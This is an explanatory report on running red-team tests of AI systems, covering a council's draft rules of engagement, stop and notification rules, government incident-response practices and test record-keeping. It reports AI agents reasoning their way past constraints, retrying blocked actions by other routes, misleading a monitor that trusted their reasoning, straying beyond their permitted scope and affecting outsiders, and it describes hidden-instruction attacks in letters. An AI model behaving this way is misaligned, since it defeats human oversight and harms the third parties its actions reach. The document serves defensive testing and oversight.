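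The evidence on agents is mixed. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped on its own. When researchers reran it from earlier points, it carried on in most cases, so Anthropic thinks it may have stopped by luck. When an automatic filter blocked Mythos 5, the model often tried a similar action by another route. In roughly 2 to 3 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, Anthropic found that the model had noticed a constraint and argued its way past it. In 42 per cent of those episodes it reasoned that the tests wouldn't check, and in 13 per cent it found a loophole in the wording.

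This risk grows with repetition, and few human teams repeat a test a thousand times. If an agent does, and it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misreading a limit in each run, the chance of at least one misreading is 63 per cent (1 − 0.999^1000), assuming the runs are independent.

Agents also seem more likely to stray when they are stuck. At least two of Anthropic's incidents began when a model had trouble reaching its intended target and looked for another. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm beforehand that each challenge has a solution. This is easy in a scripted exercise but less helpful in open-ended testing, where nobody knows whether a fault exists.

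Monitoring an agent is harder if the monitor trusts what the agent writes. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, a language model, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions during the package incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half of the actions when the reasoning was removed.

Permission also has to be more specific for an agent than for a human tester. Eurasia Review gives the example of a research agent that may inspect a project's code but may not contact the people who maintain it. A human tester would probably infer the second limit from the first. It is safer to list the systems an agent may access and block everything else, so that the boundary doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation. A person must still hold the authority, because an agent can't answer to a sheriff or a court.

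### Clauses on permission and limits

These clauses continue the council's draft, which so far covers the decision and the target. They leave the choice of attack almost entirely open.

9. **Who gives permission.** The director of housing signs for the case files and the council's email accounts, and the supplier signs for the assistant. The supplier also obtains written consent from its cloud company and from the developer of the language model, or shows that their published terms allow the test. No signature covers a system that the signatory doesn't control.
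10. **What testers may do.** They may send the test copy any letter, message or file, pose as tenants or staff within it, and try to make the assistant misuse any of its tools. They need no further approval to try a new attack of this kind.
11. **What they may not do.** They may not contact real tenants, open real case files, or attack the supplier's other customers or any system that clause 9 doesn't cover. A tester who can't tell whose system something is leaves it alone and asks.
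12. **Proof of permission.** Every tester has a signed letter with the dates, the systems and the names of two people who can confirm it by phone whenever testing is under way. The heads of security at the council and the supplier hold copies, but they don't see the attack plans.
13. **The boundary.** Nothing the test produces may reach anyone outside it. This covers emails, forms, payments and published files, and it applies even when the act that caused the effect was permitted.
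14. **The barrier.** The test copy can connect only to the language model and to a list of addresses that the council has approved. Its email tool delivers to a dummy mailbox. Each morning, and after any change or unexplained fault, someone who didn't build the barrier sends a harmless message towards an outside address that the council owns and checks that it doesn't arrive.
15. **AI agents as testers.** A named person answers for each agent and can switch it off. The agent's instructions list the systems it may touch and order it to stop if it meets any other. The barrier must hold even if the agent ignores them, and whoever monitors it judges its actions without relying on its explanations.
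16. **What the barrier hides.** The testers report which parts of the real service they could not reach, including the delivery of email, and nobody may cite the test as evidence about those parts.

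## When to stop a test, and whom to tell

Suppose that on the fourth morning of the council's test, someone sends a harmless message to check the barrier, and the message gets out. An attacking agent has been running all night, and nobody knows what else got out. The test leader has to decide whether to switch the agent off, what to save and whom to call. It is better to discuss these questions before the test starts.

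The rules can settle the escalation in advance, as a sequence of five steps:

1. A trigger, which is an event that the rules name beforehand.
2. A pause, which freezes the work so that it can continue later, or a halt, which ends it.
3. Preservation of evidence, before anyone repairs or resets the system.
4. Notification of the people who need to know.
5. A decision to resume, by a named person.

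The order can change in an emergency. If tenants' files are still leaving the building, someone should cut the connection before saving any logs.

### Triggers

| Trigger | Example | What to do first | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real personal data | A real tenant's file turns up among the invented ones | Close it and pause | The council's data protection officer |
| A third party affected | An email reaches a stranger | Halt everything and cut the connection | The stranger, and the director of housing |
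| An unexpected connection | The morning message gets out | Pause all testing | Whoever runs the test environment |
| A severe finding | A hidden instruction sends an invented file to the dummy mailbox | Save the evidence and try to confirm it | The director and the supplier |

If testers find a real file, an open connection or signs that someone outside the test has been affected, the test itself may be doing harm. A severe finding inside the barrier harms nobody, and it is what the council hired the testers to look for. A single rule for all four events would either let the test continue despite leaks of real data or end it as soon as it succeeded.

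### Continuing after a severe finding

The rules must settle in advance whether testers may continue after confirming a severe fault. The council's draft requires a second tester to reproduce a leak, so a rule that ended the test at the first leak would prevent anyone from confirming it. Stopping at confirmation would also be too early, because the director has said she will cancel the pilot if the staff who review the emails fail to catch a confirmed leak, and the testers can learn whether staff catch it only by continuing.

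Continuing a test is harder to justify when the next step would add danger but little information. A tester who has opened one forbidden file doesn't need to open a thousand to show that access controls failed. If a chatbot has given a tester half a recipe for ricin, its safeguards have already failed, and getting the other half may be dangerous and reveal little more about them.

A fault may also exist in a service that people already use. If the supplier has sold the same assistant to another council, tenants there are at risk while the testers keep working. That is a reason to tell the supplier the same day, but testing on the sealed copy can continue.

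### The practices of October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advice on handling such events, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

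All ten are voluntary, but *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an article by lawyers in National Law Review, predicts that they will become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. It also predicts that the definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for limiting the task or keeping it under human oversight. Those limits can be implicit, so an agent can cause an incident by doing something that nobody thought to forbid. A near-miss falls short of an incident but presents "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

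"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. The definition is a poor trigger for the council because it excludes some leaks of tenants' data. If a hidden instruction in a letter gets the assistant to email a real tenant's file to a stranger, an adversary directed it, so the agencies would not treat the leak as a control incident, although it could still be a cybersecurity incident. If the testers' own attacking agent strays into the supplier's billing system, that is probably a control incident. An open connection that no agent has used yet would be a near-miss. The tenant needs protection in every case, so the council should base its triggers on effects and work out later who instructed whom.

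The agencies recommend giving agents written instructions that state the scope of the task and any rules of engagement. They also advise operators to have both people and AI systems attack the controls themselves, such as barriers and monitors, before relying on them, but to use AI systems only where "out-of-scope actions could not result in harm to critical systems". They list AI red teaming of critical systems as a subject for future work. On a cautious reading, an agent could attack the council's sealed copy, but a person should test any barrier between an agent and live benefit payments.

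### Before anyone restarts

The agencies recommend test machines that are used only once, but wiping such a machine on schedule also erases the record of what went wrong. According to National Law Review, the practices therefore call for keeping the model, the test environment and the logs, including actions that the controls rejected, as far as the investigation needs them. Rerunning the test is a poor substitute for these records because the randomness of AI systems makes incidents hard to reproduce, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes.

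When the evidence includes real personal data, every copy kept extends the breach. The council can record which file the tester opened and when, and leave a single sealed copy with its data protection officer.

The conditions for restarting are demanding. The operator should:

- rebuild the system from versions it has verified;
- repair or report any weakness the agent exploited;
- check that monitors, logs, lists of permitted addresses, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work;
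- verify that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did;
- record the decision to resume and the risk that remains.

A replay uses the agent's recorded actions, so it works even if the model would now act differently, but it shows only that the controls stop the route the agent took last time. If the incident happened during model training, the repair must also avoid reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect.

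Senior leaders should allow a restart only if they are satisfied with the level of risk. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies want executives personally involved in decisions to pause or restart, once they know the risks. Executives can accept a delay that a junior engineer could not impose. They may also be the keenest to launch, so the council's director shouldn't be able to resume without someone else confirming that the repairs work.

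### Who heard, and how late

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that NIST's practices serve AI laboratories better than the outsiders their agents affect. The co-founder counts roughly 30 cases disclosed by four laboratories between July and October, and about half of them reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none belongs to the NIST document's main audience. The co-founder also objects that the recommended monitoring leaves out accounts and access tokens, which agents use to act in other people's systems.

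A security vendor has an interest in finding such gaps, and the practices do cover outsiders. Under them, operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. Outsiders should also have a way to report problems. But except where the law already requires these steps, each laboratory can choose whether to take them.

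The article cites three delays as evidence, but they measure different things. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had sent Philadelphia police an invented murder tip. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the company told the police nine days later. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI emailed the agency in charge of an Australian health-statistics portal 84 days after an agent first accessed it. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. TechRadar gives no exact dates for Google, so that figure is less certain than the other two, which rest on accounts from the police and the Australian government.

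| Case | Agent acted | Company knew | Company told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| OpenAI, health statistics | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | August, by the 12th | 10 September |

In both cases, more than half of the delay came before the company knew anything had happened. A notification deadline could have shortened the delay in Philadelphia by at most nine days, while better monitoring might have shortened it by more than two months. A deadline would have helped more in Australia, where OpenAI waited at least 29 days after discovering the breach. OpenAI attributed the wait to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking the facts is sensible, but a company can send a short warning before it finishes investigating.

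Late notice can also leave the recipient without the logs that are evidence of an intrusion. Companies typically keep such logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. An organisation told 84 days after the first intrusion would then have six days to save the records of it.

OpenAI sent its warning to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agency saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear until nine days after the email. That email would satisfy a rule that only requires testers to "notify" someone. Requiring a reply from a person who can act is safer.

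### When several tests share the same equipment

Rules of engagement bind the parties to one test and usually list contacts only for those parties. A fault in the test environment may affect many more people. The open connections in Irregular's test networks, for example, affected both Anthropic and OpenAI. A client that discovers such a fault may have no duty to tell the others affected, and may not know who they are.

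Suppose the supplier tests assistants for six councils in one environment, and one team finds the barrier open. If that team tells only the people on its own engagement, the other five teams may keep running attacking agents behind a barrier that doesn't work. Their earlier results may also need rechecking, since an agent with an internet connection could have found help that the organisers thought was out of reach.

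The October practices partly cover wider notice, calling on operators to investigate and pause similar agents and to share lessons with model developers and the companies that provide evaluations and infrastructure. Participants in a NIST workshop in May also wanted stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov. They warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use many connected services. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) leaves the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users for future work.

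Warning other users may reveal that a client is running a confidential test, or alert an attacker to a fault that nobody has repaired. But the warning can be brief, because users only need to know which equipment failed, since when, and what to check. They don't need the client's name or details of the attack. The company that runs the environment should send the warning, because only that company is likely to know everyone who uses it.

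### Whether stop rules end the search too soon

Testers running open-ended tests hope to find unexpected behaviour, but that behaviour also triggers stop rules, so a strict rule may end a run just as it becomes informative. If AISI had halted each run at the first unsanctioned contact with an outsider, it would probably have learned less about how an agent uses false identities to pressure a volunteer.

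Halting would also have spared the volunteer, and the testers could have saved the agent's state and continued the run in a sealed network with an imitation volunteer. Continuing this way recovers only part of the information lost by halting, because an agent may act differently the second time, as Anthropic's reruns showed. A restarted run shows what the agent might do but can't establish what it would have done. The organiser has to accept that loss when a real outsider is at risk, but there is usually no reason to stop a test when everything stays inside the barrier.

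People can judge whether an odd event matters, but they may be too slow. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Suppose the council's agent sends ten letters a minute. If a person takes fifteen minutes to notice a real leak and stop the agent, it sends another 150 letters, whereas an automatic stop might allow only one more.

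Automatic stops are useful only if they are rarely wrong. In a ten-day test with 6,000 letters, a false alarm on one letter in 1,000 causes six needless stops. If each stop takes twenty minutes, the testers lose two hours. At one false alarm in 50 letters, they lose 40 hours to 120 stops, which is half the test if they work eight-hour days, and they would probably switch the alarm off.

Another AI model could judge which events are serious, but Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying on AI systems alone to monitor and restrain the models under test. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI for this because there is too much data for people to read.

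A simple program can handle triggers that need no interpretation, such as traffic to an address that isn't on the approved list. The agencies also want shutdown policies to cover monitors that fail or are tampered with, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. People should judge whether a finding is severe and whether testing can safely resume. Testers may hesitate to call a pause that could delay their work by two days, so the rules should make it easy to pause and to clear a false alarm.

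### The council's stop rule

These clauses continue the council's draft.

17. **Who may stop.** Any tester, the test leader or either head of security may pause the test at any time without proving that something is wrong. Nobody loses pay for a pause they called in good faith.
18. **Automatic stops.** The test environment freezes every agent and cuts all connections if traffic reaches an unapproved address, a real tenant's reference number appears, or a monitor stops working. If the barrier blocks an attacking agent's attempt to get out, only that agent stops.
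19. **Severe findings.** A leak of invented data inside the barrier doesn't stop the test. The testers report it the same day and may continue, to confirm it, learn how far it extends and see whether reviewing staff catch it. They stop pursuing it when further steps would add danger without helping the director decide. If the supplier's other customers may have the same fault, the supplier warns them within a day.
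20. **Evidence.** Once any live leak has stopped, the test leader saves the system's state and logs, including blocked actions, before anyone repairs or resets it. The data protection officer holds the only copy of any real tenant's data.
21. **Notice.** The test leader phones the director and both heads of security within an hour of any stop that isn't a false alarm. A named council officer warns every outsider whom the test has affected within a day of discovery, even if the facts are incomplete, and keeps trying until a person replies. The data protection officer makes any report that the law requires.
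22. **Shared equipment.** If the fault may lie in equipment that other tests use, the company that runs it warns all its users the same day. The warning leaves out the council's name and the method of attack.
23. **Resuming.** The test leader may end a pause after establishing that it was a false alarm, and records why. After any other stop, the director decides in writing whether to resume. She may do so only if the council's head of security has confirmed that the barrier, monitors and shutdown mechanism work and that the repaired controls stop a replay of the incident. If the test can't finish by 30 June, she postpones her decision on the pilot.

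## The record of a test, and the judgement it leaves out

Someone who wasn't there may have to judge the council's test months after it ends, because a tenant has complained, the supplier disputes a finding, or a new director of housing wants to know why her predecessor approved the pilot. That person can rely only on what the testers wrote down and what the software saved.

TAIRC's central claim in *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* is that the real trade-off in a red-team test is between making the test easy to inspect and leaving room for judgement that testers don't record. Whether that is right depends on what a good record contains, how much of a tester's judgement can go into it, and what testers lose by keeping the record.

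### What inspectability is

Inspectability is how much an outsider can establish about a test afterwards. It is easy to confuse with other qualities people want from a test.

- Reproducibility means that the same steps give the same result again. A leak that happens once in fifty letters may not recur when a reviewer tries it, but a complete log still shows that it happened. Conversely, anyone might be able to repeat a trick on the supplier's demonstration copy without knowing which filters were on.
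- Transparency means that the public can read the record. An auditor can inspect a test whose details stay secret from everyone else.
- Correctness means that the judgement is right. If the judges call a leak minor because they believe the recipient works for the council, and he doesn't, the record is inspectable and the judgement is wrong. A reader who can see their reason can correct it.

How well someone can inspect a record also depends on what they know. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues noticed this while labelling chatbot answers (*What Counts as Attack Success?*, 2026). An annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. A reviewer who knows nothing about housing benefit could read the council's entire log and miss a wrong answer on the subject.

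### The record of one finding

TAIRC considers a screenshot weak evidence because it may leave out the earlier messages, the version, the state of the tools, or the number of tries. The table shows what the council's testers might keep for a single leak.

| Part of the record | The council's entry | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Model release, instructions, filters and permissions at 10.40 on 12 May | Whether the pilot would have the same fault |
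| Full interaction | Every letter, reply and email in order, including failed attempts | Whether earlier letters prepared the way |
| Expected behaviour | The assistant files the letter and sends nothing | Whether anything went wrong |
| Observed behaviour | It emailed an invented tenant's file to an address in the letter | What happened, as opposed to the tester's summary of it |
| Retries | First tester: 1 leak in 40 tries. Second tester: 2 in 25 | How rare the fault is |
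| Scoring | Both judges counted it as a leak under clause 6 | Who decided, and by which rule |
| Reasons for severity | The file shows income and address, and the email looks routine, so staff might approve it | Why the judges called it severe |

The instructions that the testers received belong in the record too, since Feffer and colleagues regard them as part of the method.

Keeping the full interaction lets other people score it again. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 stored answers from two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, under one automated attack. By one evaluator's scores, the attack succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time against Llama 2 and 1.9 per cent against Llama 3. By the scores of OpenAI's moderation tool, the rates were 3.5 and 7.7 per cent, which made Llama 3 the more vulnerable model. A human annotator saw little difference, at 4.2 and 5.0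 per cent. A reader with only these rates could not have told which were right, but the researchers could check the answers to see why the scores differed. The first evaluator had missed many fake news stories and fake reviews, and OpenAI's tool had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

The record should also include the raw scores and the cutoff for success. When an automated judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6 per cent with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3 per cent with a cutoff of 5. Testers may also discover long after a test that the judge was unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares automated judges' verdicts with 6,642 human-verified labels and reports that the judges often did little better than chance.

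People can check the scores without rereading every answer. All eight evaluators rejected 918 of the 1,040 answers, all eight accepted 10, and they split on the other 112. The annotator counted 48 successes. One evaluator, Llama Guard 3, missed only three of these, so a person who read just the 122 answers accepted by at least one evaluator would have found at least 45. The labels come from one annotator and the attack rarely worked, so the saving may be smaller in other tests.

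### The record of the run

A finding also depends on the equipment behind it. A column in SC Media proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, with these entries:

- the version of the test environment;
- the network policy in force;
- the list of systems that were targets;
- the model and its safeguards, as configured for that run;
- whether the run shared equipment with other customers' tests;
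- a reference to the stored evidence.

Each entry has to describe the actual run, not the plan. A record copied from the plan would have described Irregular's misconfigured test networks as isolated. The council's test environment can write most of these entries automatically. For the network policy entry, it can use the result of the harmless message someone sends each morning to check the barrier.

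Such entries matter most when someone discovers a fault in the equipment after the test. SC Media's columnist wants customers to have a right to retrospective mapping, under which the evaluator must tell them which of their past runs used a faulty configuration. Suppose the supplier finds in September that one version of its test environment stripped hidden text from letters before they reached the assistant, so that clean results on hidden instructions from that version are invalid. Without run records, the council would have to doubt the results for all 6,000 of its letters. If the records show that only 4,000 went through that version, the council can repeat the affected attacks among them and keep the rest of its results.

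The setup of a test is hard to reconstruct later. Logs expire, the people who ran the test may never have seen the environment's version number, and another team may have changed a setting without noting which runs it affected.

After the breach of Hugging Face, the company recovered roughly 17,600 of the agents' actions. The columnist cites the later independent review as an example of how much investigators can reconstruct from detailed traces. Keeping records also lets people correct their earlier interpretations. Anthropic could find its fourth incident only because it had kept the transcripts as well as the conclusions of its first review.

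### Letting reviewers see what the public should not

The council's log contains letters that work as attacks, so publishing it would help attackers. TAIRC suggests restricted annexes, controlled repositories and cleaned-up examples, and points out that a public summary and the evidence behind it can have different access rules.

The council could publish the system it tested, the kinds of attack, the number of tries, the results and the director's decision. The attack letters, the assistant's standing instructions and the logs would go into an annex that approved reviewers could read at the council's offices.

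A hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file, can connect the public summary to the annex. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash. If the council publishes the hash of its log on the last day of the test, a reviewer who opens the annex a year later can recalculate it and confirm that nobody has edited the log since. The reviewer can't tell from the hash whether the log was complete or accurate to begin with.

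An annex is useful only if someone with no stake in the result can read it. If the supplier chooses the reviewer and can veto what she writes, the public has little reason to trust her. TAIRC therefore wants the rules to disclose who selected the evaluators, who pays them, who controls publication and how disagreements are settled.

### Choosing, noticing and grading

A log records what a tester did but little of the judgement behind it. The tester has to choose what to try, notice when a reply is odd, and decide how bad a fault is. The costs in this table are rough guesses for the council's test.

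| Judgement | What someone can write down | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to try | One line on the idea and why it might work | Before the first attempt | Under a minute for each new idea |
| Noticing something odd | The expected reply, and a mark in the log where the actual reply differed | Before sending, then at the moment of noticing | Seconds for the mark, hours if someone else rereads the log |
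| Deciding how bad it is | A score, with reasons | Once the facts are in, but before the judges confer | Several people's time for every finding |

It is best to write down the reason for an attempt before seeing the result, because people who know how something turned out tend to think they expected it. In the ARIA pilot, NIST instead asked its red teamers afterwards whether they had begun with a strategy, what it was, and how they had adapted it. This avoids interrupting the testers, but their answers may make the work sound more orderly than it was. Neither method records the ideas a tester considered and dropped. She can't write down every idea, but at the end of the day she can list what she would have tried with more time, which shows readers what nobody tested.

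Noticing a problem is harder to record, because two testers may read the same reply and only one may see anything wrong. NIST asked its red teamers how often it was obvious that an application had broken a guardrail. Their answers give some idea of how much depended on the testers' skill at spotting problems.

A log also preserves the replies whose faults a tester overlooked. Suppose that 20 of the council's 6,000 replies contain a fault that nobody noticed. A second person who reads 300 of the 6,000 at random has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of reading at least one of those 20. At a minute each, that takes five hours, while reading all 6,000 would take a hundred. She must still know enough about housing benefit to recognise the fault.

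### Recording an open-ended session

Software testers have a procedure for recording exploratory work without scripting it. In *Session-Based Test Management*, Bach (2000) describes a team he led with his brother James, which followed hunches and spent as little time as possible on documents. When asked what they had done that day, some testers produced detailed notes and others said little more than that they had tested things. The brothers wanted orderly reports without restricting how the testers worked, and settled on four steps.

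1. The tester takes a charter, a short mission that names what to test or which problems to look for.
2. The tester explores for about ninety minutes without email, meetings or calls, and may leave the charter for a problem that looks important.
3. The tester completes a session sheet with notes, bugs and open questions. It also gives a rough division of time between testing, investigating bugs and setting up, and between the charter and anything else.
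4. The test manager holds a debrief, a short conversation about what happened, what it achieved, what got in the way, what remains to be done and how the tester feels about it.

A program then made about eighty checks on each sheet and combined the sheets into tables. Bach could see from the tables that his testers were spending only about a third of their time testing, which suggested that something was holding them up. The example sheet he prints allots 65, 25 and 20 per cent of the session to the three tasks, which adds up to 110, an error readers can catch because the sheet gives the figures.

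In one possible session of the council's test, the charter asks whether hidden instructions in a letter can make the assistant send out a tenant's data. The tester, who used to work in a housing office, hides an instruction in white text and then in a scanned form, and the assistant ignores both. Next she writes as a landlord instead of a tenant. The assistant ignores the hidden instruction again, but its reply mentions the tenant's recent stay in hospital. The letter didn't mention this, so the assistant must have taken it from the case file.

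She marks the place in the log and departs from her charter. Over the next 25 minutes she sends six ordinary letters from invented landlords, with no hidden text, and two of the replies contain details of a tenant's health. Then she fills in the sheet, and under open questions she writes, "What may a landlord know about a tenant?"

At the debrief, the test leader asks why she wrote as a landlord. She says that in her old job landlords rang more often than tenants did. That reason wasn't on the sheet, and it gives the team a new charter to try letters from anyone with a connection to a tenant. The council's scoring rule counts only names, addresses and incomes as leaks, so the health details go to the director as a separate serious problem.

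A test leader with four testers, each running three sessions a day, would spend two hours a day on ten-minute debriefs. Bach found the method especially demanding for the manager. When his team tried working without debriefs, the sheets became poor and the figures meaningless.

In Bach's approach, if a tester spends almost the whole session on something outside the charter, the manager rewrites the charter to match. The council's test leader should keep the original charter as well, so that readers can see what the team meant to examine but didn't.

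Bach's article is a practitioner's account of a method still new to him, and it doesn't compare teams that used it with teams that didn't. He accepts a colleague's point that good testing doesn't strictly need this structure, and recommends it when accountability is especially important. Bolton goes further in *An Exploratory Tester’s Notebook*, arguing that people can learn more about a product from such notes than from a script, because the notes concentrate on what actually happened.

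### How far raters agree about harm

Severity is the easiest judgement to write down, because judges can take their time and several can grade the same fault, but their grades often conflict. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's early models. Testers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and three reviewers then rated a random sample of 1,000 transcripts on the same scale. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

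| Raters | Scale | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The tester and three reviewers | Five points | 0.32 |
| The tester and three reviewers | Success (3 or 4) or not | 0.49 |
| The three reviewers only | Success or not | 0.55 |

Ganguli and colleagues call the agreement between raters poor to fair. It improved a little when they left out the tester's own rating, which is a reason not to let testers be the only judges of their success. Lack of knowledge may explain some of the disagreement, since the researchers weren't sure the crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to tell whether instructions for making a drug were dangerous.

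Experts don't necessarily agree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used the same detailed rubric and practised with it together for 90 minutes. Their ratings of the severity of potential harm had a reliability of 0.186, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. A second measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.001, about what chance would produce. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide than about answers on attention-deficit disorder.

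*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) reports much stronger agreement, with an alpha of about 0.80. Its 17 trained annotators rated 2,904 answers on a five-point scale that described the consequences at each level. Van Doren and Ford both work for Appen, which sells annotation and so has an interest in showing that annotation is reliable.

The measures may account for part of the difference. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) explains that statistics that correct for chance can fall sharply when nearly every case gets the same label. Suppose two reviewers rate 100 replies and disagree on 4. Kappa, one such statistic, is 0.92 if each reviewer calls half of the replies harmful, but 0.48 if each calls only 4 harmful, because two people who nearly always say "harmless" will usually agree by chance.

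This may have lowered the psychiatrists' figures. One of them gave an average severity rating of 4.73 out of 5, and the three psychiatrists' ratings were typically only about half a point from their shared average. In Van Doren and Ford's study, too, agreement was lowest for the model that refused most often. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that most disagreements were between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and that raters hardly ever chose opposite ends of the scale. The council can probably trust its judges to tell severe harm from trivial harm, but a decision that depends on the difference between two neighbouring grades is less reliable.

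Averaging the grades would hide disagreement between the judges. One psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4 for how clearly they stated the limits of AI, and another gave 163 of those same answers a 2. An average of 3 would represent neither opinion. Judges who settle on a final score should also keep their original scores. NIST published both sets for the ARIA pilot, in which assessors found a violation in 29 per cent of their definite answers before calibration and in 18 per cent (49 of 267) after it.

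Users of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard method for grading vulnerabilities in computer security, disagree too. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) describes a survey of 196 of them. When 59 rated the same vulnerabilities again in a second survey, 68 per cent gave a different severity rating from their first. If they had written down their reasons the first time, a reader could tell whether they had learned something in between or only changed their minds. Most of those surveyed knew about the system's problems and still found it useful.

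### Whether recording drives out judgement

One side of TAIRC's trade-off is desirable, but the other, unrecorded judgement, is a defect that nobody wants for its own sake. An organiser who accepts a thinner record hopes to gain something else, such as more time for attacks, or testers who are free to follow hunches without having to defend them. The claim is therefore incomplete unless it includes what testers give up by recording.

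Testers may give up their best ideas if the rules require them to justify each one. Much expertise is tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to state it, so a tester may try a letter simply because it feels promising. The psychiatrists' ratings give this worry some support. They rated the severity and the likelihood of harm separately, but the two sets of ratings were highly correlated (0.914). Jafari and colleagues infer that the psychiatrists relied on one overall impression of risk. If so, the completed form shows more detail than their judgement contained.

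But interviews of 45 to 60 minutes revealed much of what the form had missed. One psychiatrist asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another cared whether it would lead a person to seek help or to close the chat. The third looked for awareness of culture, and gave high marks for boundaries only to answers that stated them explicitly. This fits that psychiatrist's score of 2 for 332 of the 360 answers. In an interview, people may make their reasons sound neater than they were, and even if the reasons are good, a reader can't learn from them how the first psychiatrist recognises a dangerous answer.

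The argument from tacit expertise is therefore a sound objection to long forms and to any rule that testers must justify an idea before trying it, but it is a weak objection to a log, which records what an expert does without requiring an explanation. The council can record that a tester acted on a hunch, what she tried, and whether it worked. After several tests, the council would also have some idea of how good her hunches are.

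Testers may also produce whatever the record counts. Chouldechova and colleagues note that people traditionally used red teaming to learn what kinds of weakness a system had, but now increasingly use it to calculate success rates. Some crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' study repeatedly asked for an insulting term for X that starts with Y, changing X and Y each time. This let them complete more paid tasks with little thought about whether the attacks were useful.

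Payment explains this better than record-keeping does, and the researchers could spot it because they had the transcripts. An organiser can keep the same log and pay testers by the day. Bach's team removed another bad incentive by counting a session with two testers as two sessions, so nobody lost credit by helping a colleague. Bach still warned that a persuasive tester could distort the sheets and the debrief, and that accurate figures can mislead when some testers are far more productive than others.

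This objection still applies wherever counts affect pay, promotion or the headline of a report. Testers who know that a stranger will read every attempt may also avoid ideas that look foolish. That seems plausible, but neither Bach nor Ganguli and colleagues compared testers who kept records with testers who didn't.

### When a court can demand the record

In a US lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. At a 2026 panel reported in TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law*, the security consultant Kip Boyle warned that these may include a red team's records. If a company chose not to fix a problem the team found, the record could become damning evidence against it. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke acknowledge in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that this risk gives companies a reason to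 write less down.

Eichen and colleagues propose running some tests through lawyers. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients made to obtain or give legal advice. When they wrote, President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force, and no court had ruled on whether privilege covers AI red teaming. They expected that privilege would probably apply if a lawyer directed the test in order to advise on compliance with the law.

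To decide whether a test is privileged, most courts ask which purpose was dominant. A test of whether a hiring tool discriminates unlawfully has a stronger claim to privilege than a general check of performance, which has a weak one. After a data breach, the retailer Target ran one investigation for business purposes and another under its outside lawyers, and the court accepted that the lawyers' investigation was privileged. Eichen and colleagues suggest dividing AI tests in the same way, preferably between different teams.

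Keeping a report privileged conflicts with letting outsiders inspect it. A company that shows a regulator part of a privileged report, or even a summary, may lose protection for the rest, so Eichen and colleagues say the safest course is to disclose nothing or as little as possible. Inside the company, only people who need the findings for their work should see them. A company can therefore have its experts write down every judgement and still leave outsiders unable to inspect the test. TAIRC's trade-off does not cover this case, because the judgement has been recorded but outsiders are not allowed to read it.

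Keeping no records of a test protects a company less than it might hope. Privilege covers communications, not facts, so opposing lawyers can still question employees about what they learned from the test. On the panel, the attorney David Patariu said that regulators and boards will ask for documentation, and that a company that can't prove it tested will seem to have an inadequate security programme. He added that claiming privilege only after engineers have run an ordinary test looks like an attempt to hide documents. A company can make an unfixed finding less damaging by recording why it left the fault alone, for instance because another safeguard covers it.

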